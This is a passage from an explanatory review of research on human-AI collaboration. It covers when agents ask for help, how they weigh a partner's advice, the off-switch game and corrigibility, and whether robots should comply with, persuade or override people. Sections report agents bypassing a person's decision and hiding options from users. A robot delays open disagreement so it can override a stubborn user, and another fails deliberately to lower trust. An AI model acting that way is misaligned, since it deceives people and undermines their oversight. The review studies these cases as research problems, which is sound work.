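It might seem that an agent with other work to do can afford to ask later. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose a single search is enough to settle whether the records contain the answer, and there is a 50% chance that they do. The person is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and an interruption, an answer and each period of delay all cost 1. The expected costs are:

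| Other work left | Ask immediately | Search first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | **3.10** |
| One period | **3.55** | 3.60 |

When the agent has no other work, searching first costs 1.1 for the first period. If the search fails, interrupting the person adds a cost of 1, waiting an average of two periods adds 2, and the answer adds 1. The expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. An agent with work left can do some of it while the person answers, whereas searching postpones that work. The saving is only 0.05 here, but that is enough to change the best choice.

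Being able to withdraw a question also affects when the agent should ask. If asking meant giving up the search, asking immediately in the second row would cost 4.00 instead of 3.55, and the agent should search first. Withdrawal therefore lowers the total cost even though it raises the chance from 50% to 75% that the person has to answer, so an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily using the person's time badly.

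### Why each question can't have its own score

With several agents, the obvious method is to score each waiting question by its urgency and the chance that a search will make it unnecessary, then have the person answer the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal if it depends only on the agent's own task. Their example has three tasks with no other work left, and a person who is always available:

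| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that one search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The other costs are small. With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first while B's agent searches, for an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first.

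The order changes because C always needs the person's answer. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both need answers afterward. If the person answers B first, A's search will probably succeed in the meantime, so the person can answer C next. A and B themselves have not changed, so a score based on each task alone would rank them the same way in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

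### The pairwise policy

Planning for all the tasks together would solve this, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves small problems exactly and combines the results. It calculates V_i, the lowest expected cost of task i if its agent had the person to itself, and V_ij, the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share the person. The difference is the price of sharing:

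Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j

Suppose two agents have no work left to do until the same person answers their questions, and that person is available half the time. Each period of delay loses 4 units of value on the first task and 1 on the second. The person should answer the first question first. This delays the second task by two extra periods on average, an expected loss of 2 units.

The policy estimates the future cost of all the tasks by adding up the single-task costs and the prices for every pair:

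Estimated cost = Σ V_i + Σ Δ_ij

In each period, the planner compares the possible plans for who asks, who searches and whose question the person answers. It chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost, then repeats the calculation once the outcome is observed.

This policy is optimal when no more than two tasks still lack their information. When only the person can supply what is missing, it is within a factor of two of the optimum. No such guarantee holds in general while searches can still succeed. Wang and colleagues give a test that can bound the error in a particular case, but running it takes about as much computation as finding the optimal plan.

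In simulations, the policy did much better than its guarantees. Over 864 sets of three or four tasks, its expected cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was on average 18.2% lower than that of always asking the most urgent question without searching, and 28.7% lower than that of searching once and then asking.

Most of that advantage comes from weighing searches against questions properly within each task. A version that did this but planned as if every agent had its own person averaged only 1.24% above the optimum, although its worst result was 21% above. The prices matter more when many agents compete for one person. In separate simulations, they saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. The policy took only 44 milliseconds per decision with 48 tasks.

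All these results assume that the policy has correct values for how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in one case the cost was more than 10% above it. When the value for the person's availability was too low, the version without prices did better.

They also tested the policy with real language-model agents running on gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver by an unstated deadline. Each search returned six documents, many of them outdated or irrelevant. The agents made every choice correctly, so differences in cost came only from coordination.

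When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less on average than the version without prices, though the difference varied widely across the ten sets of tasks (standard deviation 27.2 percentage points). For a single agent, a search costing 1.5 with a 24% chance of success wasn't worthwhile, so the version without prices never searched and asked all four questions. The pairwise policy averaged 3.6 searches and three questions, because a successful search also left the person free for another agent. When searches were expensive but the person was always available, the two versions made the same choices.

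The model leaves out the problem that Gulati and colleagues studied, because its agents never act on a guess. They do only work that doesn't depend on the missing information, and then they wait. The model also assumes that every answer is correct and that the person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next. People tend to check in for a while and answer several questions at once, so a good policy would have questions ready when they do.

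### A robot that learns when to ask for help

A robot exploring a tunnel can't always tell whether it is stuck or just slow, or whether a person could help. The usual solution is a fixed rule, such as alerting the operator when the robot has hardly moved for 12 seconds. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to predict when help would improve its progress. The operator helps by placing waypoints on a map for the robot to drive to.

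The robot's choice between alerting its operator and carrying on alone is modeled as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether help would be useful. A neural network summarizes the last 100 time steps of the robot's speed, change of position, explored area, time since the last alert and a map of how difficult the nearby ground is to cross. The robot uses this summary instead of calculating an explicit belief, and the network estimates the long-term value of each option from it. The network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make by itself and how much an intervention would help, which makes the summary more informative.

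The training data came from 134 simulated explorations, divided into more than 99,000 overlapping or separate sequences. The robot learned from these records without trying out new alerts, using a method that lowers the estimated value of actions the data rarely contain. It received +1 for each step in which it explored new ground and −1 for each step in which it didn't. If an alert led to an intervention and then to progress, the reward was:

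1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−increase in explored area))

This gave between 6 and 11 points, while an intervention without progress lost 1 point. When the operator didn't respond, the robot lost 1 point if it then made progress alone and gained 1 point if it stayed stuck.

The large reward credits the operator with all the progress after an intervention, including any the robot would have made anyway. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by replaying 40 situations in simulation with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help, so the interventions did make a difference.

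They then used simulations to compare the learned policy with the fixed rule, a rule based on the two predictions, and LinUCB, which estimates the immediate reward of asking but doesn't plan ahead. With simulated novice operators, the robot explored an average of 217 m² with the learned policy, 190 m² with the fixed rule, and about 205 m² with each of the other two. The learned policy also did best with simulated experts.

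Twenty people, mostly novices, later supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking its identification of objects. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions:

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

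The differences between the learned policy and the fixed rule were statistically significant on all four measures. Recovery after an alert was also faster on average with the learned policy (11.0 seconds compared with 14.0), but that difference wasn't significant, and neither was the difference in people's trust in the robot. This is good evidence that the learned policy beats a fixed rule for this task, but the outdoor study didn't include the other two alternatives, which had come closer to the learned policy in simulation.

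The robot's inputs don't include what the operator is doing when it sends an alert. Participants said alerts were most useful while they were busy checking objects, because they didn't have to keep watching the robot. But an operator doing a more delicate job might prefer the robot to wait, and this policy can't distinguish the two situations.

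## Judging whether the partner is mistaken or better informed

An operator who answers a robot's call for help may send it toward ground that the robot's sensors mark as dangerous. The operator could be wrong, or could have seen something on another camera. The robot often can't check who is right before it has to move, so it needs a way to weigh the operator's choice against its own evidence.

### The partner's choice as evidence

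Suppose exactly one of two routes is safe, and the agent is 70% sure that it is the left one. The partner then chooses the right. If r is the probability that the partner picks the safe route, whichever that is, Bayes' rule gives:

P(left is safe | partner chooses right) = 0.7(1 − r) / (0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r)

If the partner is correct 90% of the time, the agent's confidence in the left route falls from 0.7 to about 0.21, and it should take the right route. If the partner is correct 60% of the time, the agent's confidence falls only to about 0.61, and it should still go left. The two routes are equally likely to be the better one when 0.7(1 − r) = 0.3r, where r is the probability that the partner is correct, which gives r = 0.7. In general, the agent should switch to the partner's choice when the partner's reliability exceeds the agent's initial confidence.

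This rule assumes that both errors are equally bad and that the partner is equally reliable whichever route is safe. The agent learns less from the choice of a partner who tends to go right out of habit. If the partner goes right 90% of the time when the right route is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't, the agent's confidence in the left route again falls only to 0.61.

The formula also assumes that, given which route is safe, the partner's choice is independent of the evidence behind the agent's 70%. If it isn't, the partner's overall record can mislead the agent. Suppose that in 100 earlier decisions the two agreed 80 times, with the partner correct in 78 of them, and disagreed 20 times, with the partner correct in 12. The partner was correct 90% of the time overall, but in only 60% of the disagreements. If the agent was about as confident in those disagreements as it is now, it can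 use the 60% directly instead of the formula. It should still go right, but with 60% confidence rather than the 79% the formula would give.

### When both rely on the same information

Agreement can mislead the agent too. If the partner had also chosen left, a 90% reliable partner with independent evidence would have raised the agent's confidence from 0.70 to about 0.95. But if the partner had only read the same map as the agent, that confidence should have stayed at 0.70.

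Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what happens when a decision-maker overlooks such an overlap, an error called correlation neglect. In their model, two parties estimate the same number from a common pool of clues. Each averages the clues it has. The decision-maker then combines the adviser's estimate with its own as if the two had no clues in common. The expected squared error is:

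Error = 1/T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The three τ terms are precisions (one divided by the variance) for what was known beforehand, the decision-maker's clues and the adviser's clues. The overlap λ is the share of the adviser's clues that the decision-maker already has. Suppose each party has four clues, each clue has a precision of 0.25, and τ₀ is 1. The model then gives these errors:

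| Clues in common | Ignore the adviser | Treat the estimates as independent | Allow for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

If the careless decision-maker shares three clues with the adviser, it gains nothing from the advice, and if they share four, it would do better to ignore the adviser. Amin and colleagues prove that when λ is below one half, advice always helps even a careless decision-maker. When λ is above one half, advice helps only if the adviser's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), so a weak adviser who mostly repeats known facts does harm.

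In the paper by Amin and colleagues, the careless decision-maker is a person and the adviser is an AI system. The formula is the same with the roles reversed, so it also applies to an agent whose designer has assumed independence. Using it requires an estimate of the overlap, and they leave measuring that to future work.

Overlapping evidence can also make a disagreement more informative. If the partner has seen everything behind the agent's 70% and still goes right, either they have further evidence that outweighs it or they have made a mistake. If the partner is competent, further evidence is the more likely explanation.

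### Learning how reliable suggestions are

A new partner has no record, so the agent has to learn their reliability while using their advice. Asmar and Kochenderfer do this by adding the adviser's reliability to the hidden state. The agent considers five types of adviser, each with its own value of the rationality parameter β, from 0 (random suggestions) to 10. Each suggestion then updates the belief about the world and the adviser together:

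b′(s′, β′) ∝ P(o | a, s′) × P(suggestion | s′, β′) × Σ P(s′, β′ | s, β, a) b(s, β), summing over s and β

In a simpler version with two invented partner types, the agent is 70% sure that the left-hand route is the safe one. It thinks its partner is equally likely to be careful (correct 90% of the time) or careless (correct 50% of the time). When the partner chooses the right-hand route, the agent's confidence in the left-hand route falls to 50%, and its belief that the partner is careful falls from 50% to about 40%. That belief then rises to 64% if the right-hand route proves safe, or drops to 17% if the left-hand route does.

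Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on a game in which the agent chases an opponent it usually can't see, with a simulated adviser suggesting a move at every step. The average scores per round were:

| Adviser's β | No advice | Advice taken at face value | Agent knows β | Agent learns β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.7 | −13.7 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| 2 | −10.7 | −7.7 | −4.9 | −5.0 |
| 5 | −10.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

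Even the poor adviser helped an agent that knew how much to discount the advice, and learning the reliability cost almost nothing.

In another version, the agent had to use a turn to ask for each suggestion. With an adviser who answered at random, the learning agent asked 0.33 times per round, while an agent that assumed a good adviser asked 21.6 times and scored much worse. When the learning agent allowed for a 5% chance per step that the adviser's type would change, it was better able to react when the advice got worse. But it also kept drifting back toward believing that the adviser could be any type, so it went on asking the random adviser 5.75 times per round.

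The method did less well in a game where a rover looks for valuable rocks and loses one point for each suggestion. The learning agent never asked for suggestions, even when the adviser was nearly perfect. With that adviser, an agent that assumed its adviser was good scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 without advice. An agent that starts out doubtful and loses points for asking may never discover how good its adviser is.

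The advisers were all simulated. They mostly chose as if they knew the true state and then made random errors, which poorly describes someone who has seen one hazard and missed another. The update also assumes that, given the state, the suggestion is independent of the agent's own observation, so it would overestimate the reliability of an adviser who works from the agent's camera feed.

### When a poor choice is a message

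A partner may also deliberately choose something slightly worse to tell the agent what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an assistance game in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would then conclude only that θ is below 0.5. If it initially considered all values of θ equally likely, it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each would be a mistake if the person were working alone, but here it lowers the value of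 the person's own output by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

A robot that takes every action literally can become impossible to correct. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person wants one of two shapes. For the first shape, the next block has to go at the side. For the second, it can go at the side or on top. If the robot's belief in the first shape is b, a block at the side raises it to:

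b′ = 2b / (1 + b)

Starting from 0.2, this gives only 0.33, so the robot builds the second shape. A block on top would also lead it to build the second shape. A person who wants the first shape therefore has no move that gets it built.

The remedy is for the robot to consider what a person would do if they were trying to be understood. Such a person would put the block on top if they wanted the second shape, because only that shape allows it, so a block at the side must mean they want the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning is enough to identify the goal and reach an optimal solution. But a person who wants the second shape may put a block at the side without thinking about the robot, which would then infer the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this reasoning makes the robot easier to steer even if its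 model of the person is inaccurate.

### The off-switch game

So far the agent has used the partner's choice as evidence and then decided for itself. It could also leave the decision to the partner. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has a reason to do this if it wants what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The agent can act without permission, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

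Suppose the action is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. Then:

Acting: 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2

Waiting: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8

The agent gains by waiting because the person will stop the action only if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by waiting for a rational person's decision, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning applies to asking a question when asking has no downside, since the answer can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

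Now let the person make the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is worth:

0.6 × 3 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 4 × e = 1.8 − 3.4e

Deferring is worth more than the 0.2 expected from acting immediately as long as the person's error rate, e, is below about 0.47. The agent should therefore defer even to someone who is wrong 40% of the time, because its own estimate is so uncertain. If it were 80% sure that the action was good, it should defer only when e is below 25%, and at 95% the limit is about 7%. An agent that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a perfect person and loses by deferring to anyone else, which is a good reason to worry about overconfident agents.

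People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also analyze a noisily rational person, for an agent whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Gain from waiting = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how fast the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, so it is higher when the person's decisions track the action's value. P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is the agent's expected loss if corrections came at random.

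Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that an agent becomes less useful if designers try to secure deference by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies. The loss is greater when the agent has many actions to choose from. In the game, the person is the agent's only source of information about the action. If the agent could learn the action's value elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide.

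Later papers relax other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of beliefs and human errors, and proves that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the agent is uncertain because it has to learn people's preferences.

### What obedience costs

An agent that receives many orders can learn from them what the person wants, and then notice when an order doesn't fit. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, measure the benefit as the autonomy advantage:

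Autonomy advantage = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of following the order]

In one analysis, the person and the robot share a goal, each decision is independent of the next, and the person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. Under these assumptions, a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never errs. The more often the person errs, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants, because the orders are noisier evidence.

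The result changes when the model is wrong. Suppose a robot's model includes only the weight and distance of three bottles, and one bottle is in the middle on both counts:

| Bottle | Weight | Distance | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 kg | 20 cm | Water |
| B | 2 kg | 40 cm | Medicine |
| C | 3 kg | 60 cm | Water |

The model assumes that the person's preference is a weighted sum of weight and distance, and no coefficients make B the single best choice. When the person asks for B because they need the medicine, the robot treats the order as an error and brings something else. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. When in doubt, a designer should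 therefore include more reasons why a person might want something.

How a robot learns preferences from orders also affects whether it obeys. A robot that picks the preferences under which the orders are most likely (the maximum-likelihood estimate) will follow the person's first order if any preference in its model could justify it. Its actions also don't depend on how error-prone it assumes the person to be. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over all possible preferences, has neither property.

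Milli and colleagues use the first property as a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it often wouldn't have, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. The test recovered much of the loss from missing features and did little harm when none were missing.

### When each side has private observations

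In both of these models, the agent knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its partially observable off-switch game, the person and the agent each see part of the situation. They still share a payoff, play one round, and know the rules of the game. The person is rational, and neither loses anything when the agent waits for the person's decision.

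In one example, an agent has code that will delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the agent knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, a person on version 1.0 expects a payoff of −1 and refuses, while a person on version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best joint plan, the agent runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an agent may have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person even when it shares that person's goal.

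Deciding whether to defer is straightforward only in the extreme cases. Garber and colleagues prove that there is an optimal plan in which the agent always defers if its observations add nothing to what the person knows, and one in which it never defers if the person's observations add nothing to its own.

Between these extremes, giving one side more information never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan, but it can make the agent defer less. In a variant of the file example, the best plan is for the agent to always wait when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but to run one type of code without asking when the person can see the whole number.

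Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the agent one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Restricting what the person can send may also reduce waiting. This happens because waiting is itself a signal. In the file example, a person who knows the plan can tell that the code is new when the agent waits. Extra information or messages make new joint plans possible, and the best of these may use the signal differently.

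These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Garber and colleagues also point out that a higher payoff isn't always what the person wants, since the payoff may leave out some of what they care about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore gives the agent a small set of separate utilities instead of a single shared payoff, and proves that, in an adapted one-round version of the game, these utilities guarantee that the agent accepts being switched off.

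A signal also works only if the person understands it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The action is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the expected value is:

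0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

The operator would therefore allow the action even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so a robot that predicts this doesn't ask, and the shelf comes down. If the operator understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, they would stop the action. Tong shows that over repeated rounds the operator can learn this from the outcomes and from the robot's requests. The failure occurs partly because the robot can only proceed or ask. A real robot could say that the bracket is broken, or leave the item where it is.

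### Hiding information from the partner

An agent that can't explain itself may be able to steer the person by changing what they see. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but shown the person more. In one of their examples, a person asks for a list of versions of a software package. The agent knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software but can't say so. Its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that the person picks one that works.

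Emmons and colleagues prove that the agent never needs to do this if it has no private information, or if it can send the person everything it knows without penalty. They also show that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere. The removal can be part of such a policy because a person who knows the policy can tell from the shorter list which versions are compatible. A person who doesn't know the policy only sees fewer versions.

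Two other incentives come from how people choose. If people pick whatever is best for them at the moment, the agent may present a false choice to find out what they prefer. If people make more errors when the options are close in value, less detail may help them. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A person learns only which option is better from a short summary, but also learns its value from the full manual. For a noisily rational person with β = 1, the average value of the chosen option is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

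The difference is tiny and comes from a formula for human error, not from observing people, so it would be weak grounds for hiding anything. In a simulated shopping game, Emmons and colleagues found that hiding products became more worthwhile as the agent's private information increased, but that hiding them also destroyed information only the person had.

### What sharing observations can repair

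Most of these problems shrink if both parties share what they know before either decides. In the file example, an agent that reports the type of code can always wait. The person then allows only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, compared with 1.75 for the best plan without sharing. Planning also becomes easier because, as Emmons and colleagues note, the problem turns from a Dec-POMDP into an ordinary POMDP if both sides share all their private information.

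Sharing evidence works better than sharing conclusions. In the model of Amin and colleagues, two parties have four clues each, three of them in common. If they combine their conclusions and correctly allow for the overlap, their error is 0.47. If they instead list their clues and count each of the five once, the error falls to 0.44. A coding agent that reports "the branch has three commits from last week that exist nowhere else" is more useful than one that reports 80% confidence that deleting it is a mistake, because the person can tell whether they already knew about the commits.

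The theorems assume that communication takes no effort and that the other party understands every message. In practice the person has to read and check the messages, and can miss the one fact that matters in a long report. A partial report may still be worth sending, but the results on limited communication show that it won't necessarily make the agent more willing to defer. Sharing information also doesn't help with facts that neither party has, or with reasons that the agent's model can't represent, such as the medicine in the bottle.

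After a full exchange of information, the agent has less reason to think the partner knows something it doesn't. If the partner still chooses the right-hand route, they may want something different from what the agent assumed, or either the partner or the agent may have misjudged the evidence. A record of how earlier disagreements turned out can help the agent tell which is more likely, but only if it includes cases where the agent was wrong.

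## Complying with, persuading or overriding a partner who seems wrong

An agent may still think its partner is making a mistake even after allowing for everything the partner might know. It can then go along with them, try to change their mind, or take over. The choice depends partly on how much the mistake matters and on whether the partner is willing to change course, which the agent may be able to learn only by disagreeing with them.

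### Insisting only while it might work

Nikolaidis and colleagues designed their two-bottle robot to infer both which bottle the person wants and the person's adaptability α, which is how likely they are to switch to the robot's choice. The model keeps α fixed during the task.

The person has to infer the robot's goal too, from how the arm moves. If it moves right, they conclude that it is going for the right bottle. If it moves straight ahead, they consider the two bottles equally likely. The model assumes that people react only to the robot's latest move. For someone who wants the left bottle, the chance of switching at each step is:

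P(switch) = α × P(robot appears to be heading right)

With α = 0.5, a move to the right changes the person's mind half the time, and a move straight ahead a quarter of the time. Each step also has a penalty, which stands in for lost trust and grows with how clearly the robot is disagreeing:

Penalty = 0.32 × P(robot appears to be heading right)

The right bottle has a reward of 11 and the left bottle has a reward of 10, so the robot can gain at most 1 by insisting. If we ignore discounting and assume that every step of disagreement is a clear move to the right, three steps against someone who never changes their mind have a total penalty of 0.96, which leaves a gain of 0.04. Four steps have a penalty of 1.28, which is more than the robot can gain.

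If the person switches with probability α after each step, and switching ends the penalties, the penalties last 1/α steps on average, or fewer if the arm reaches the bottle first. The expected penalty is therefore at most 0.32/α. When α is above 0.32, this limit is less than 1, and persisting is worthwhile however far away the bottle is. When α is 0.25, persisting is worthwhile over five steps (an expected penalty of 0.98) but not over six (1.05).

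The robot doesn't know α, but it can learn about it from how the person responds. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities on the five levels from 0 to 1, can read the person's goal perfectly from the joystick, and can turn back without loss. The average α is 0.5, so one move to the right is worth 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. If the person keeps pushing left, the average falls to 0.25. A second attempt is then worth 0.25 − 0.32 = −0.07, so the robot should give in.

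In simulation, the robot gave in to a user with α = 0 and led a user with α = 0.75 to the right-hand bottle. But some users with α = 0 also ended up there, because they happened to start by pushing forward. By the time the robot learned how stubborn they were, it was already close to that bottle, so it kept going. The penalty thus gives the robot a reason to delay open disagreement. A forward move is consistent with either bottle, so the robot can override a stubborn user with the least penalty by going forward first and turning right near the end.

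With rewards of 11 and 10, the left bottle is only slightly worse than the other. If the arm couldn't lift the left bottle, so that reaching it were worth nothing, the robot would gain 11 by insisting and would resist a stubborn person for up to 34 steps. Changing that one number would effectively let the robot override the person. The 0.32 is also a design choice, so it doesn't show how much trust a disagreement really loses.

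### The two-bottle experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 51 people to clear the table. After two practice sessions, each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers made the other one the robot's preferred goal. Neither bottle was really better. Each person then did the task three times with one of three robots:

| Robot | People | Which bottle they steered toward |
|---|---|---|
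| Always goes to its preferred bottle | 18 | Made no difference to where the arm went |
| Insists only if the person seems adaptable | 16 | 9 steered toward the robot's choice in the last trial, 12 in at least one |
| Follows the person | 17 | 15 steered toward their own choice in every trial |

Only one of the people who changed their minds with the adaptive robot gave a reason unrelated to what it did. Average task reward was highest with the fixed robot, then the adaptive one, then the compliant one, and both differences were significant. That order was almost guaranteed because the reward depended only on which bottle the arm reached, so the large number of people who switched is more informative.

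Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the fixed robot (p = 0.010). Average trust was highest for the compliant robot, but the difference between it and the adaptive robot wasn't significant, which doesn't prove that people trusted the two equally. The standard error for the adaptive robot was 0.18, and if answers about the compliant robot varied as much, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about half a point either way. The study could easily have missed a real drop in trust that large. To show that trust was about equal, researchers would need more participants and a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference they would ignore.

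Even the comparison with the fixed robot may be flawed. Nikolaidis and colleagues write that they warned the adaptive and compliant groups that the robot might not follow their inputs, but they don't mention warning the fixed group. If they didn't, surprise could explain some of that group's lower trust.

### Planning around trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, reversed the roles, so that the person decides whether to override the robot. Their trust-POMDP treats the person's trust as a hidden state with seven levels. The robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, one at a time. Whenever it reaches for something, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The rewards are:

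| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person's trust determines b, their belief that the robot will succeed with a given object. The model then predicts what they will do:

P(let it continue) = 1 / (1 + e^−v)

Here v is b times the reward for success plus (1 − b) times the reward for failure. For the glass, if b is 0.5, v is −3 and the person lets the robot continue 5% of the time. If b is 0.9, v is 1.8 and the person lets it continue 86% of the time. For a bottle, the person lets it continue 62% of the time even when b is 0.5, because dropping a bottle does no harm.

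Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high. The trust model predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it had more free parameters. This is fairly weak evidence that the robot needs to track trust.

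In the main experiments, 201 people online and 20 in person worked with either the trust-POMDP robot or one that ignored trust. Both robots always succeeded if people let them continue. The robot that ignored trust reached first for the glass, which had the highest reward, and people often stopped it. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. With the trust-POMDP robot, people intervened on the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person, and total reward was significantly higher in both settings (p = 0.006 and p = 0.004).

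Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones, and the robot that ignored trust attempted its most impressive pick-up first. They did not test a robot that attempted its pick-ups in a fixed order from safest to riskiest, which might have done just as well without estimating trust.

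### Failing on purpose

People can also trust a robot too much. Chen and colleagues considered a robot that drops the wine glass 90% of the time. The expected reward for letting it try is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should take over. The researchers also let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and lowered the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3.

In this version, the robot's best policy is to start with the can and see whether the person intervenes. If they do, their trust is probably already low, and the robot reaches for the glass, expecting them to intervene again. If they don't, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles until their trust has fallen, and then reaches for the glass.

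Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged a reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximize trust. This supports the idea that more trust isn't always better. But Chen and colleagues never tried deliberate failure with people, so they don't know how someone would react to finding out that the robot had failed on purpose. They used deliberate failure because the arm couldn't speak. A robot that could say "I usually drop glasses" would have been a more useful comparison than one that maximizes trust.

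### Predicting whether people will accept an intervention

Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, dropped the assumption that the robot knows best. In their game, a person steers a robot across a frozen lake, and both can misjudge which squares are slippery. The person is right 90% of the time in clear air and 40% in fog, while the robot is right 75% of the time in both. When the person picks a move, the robot can allow it, block it, or replace it with its own, and can explain why it intervened. The person can then go along with the robot or oppose it.

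The method, Bayes-POMCP, estimates the probability that a person will comply. It represents its uncertainty with beta distributions, which it can update by counting acceptances and refusals. In a simplified version that starts with one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal, three real acceptances and one real refusal give an estimate of 4/6, or about 67%. The robot then simulates possible futures with a tree search based on POMCP. In some, the simulated person complies, and in the rest they mostly choose what looks best to them. An intervention that the person would probably resist therefore has a lower value, even if the robot is right about the ice.

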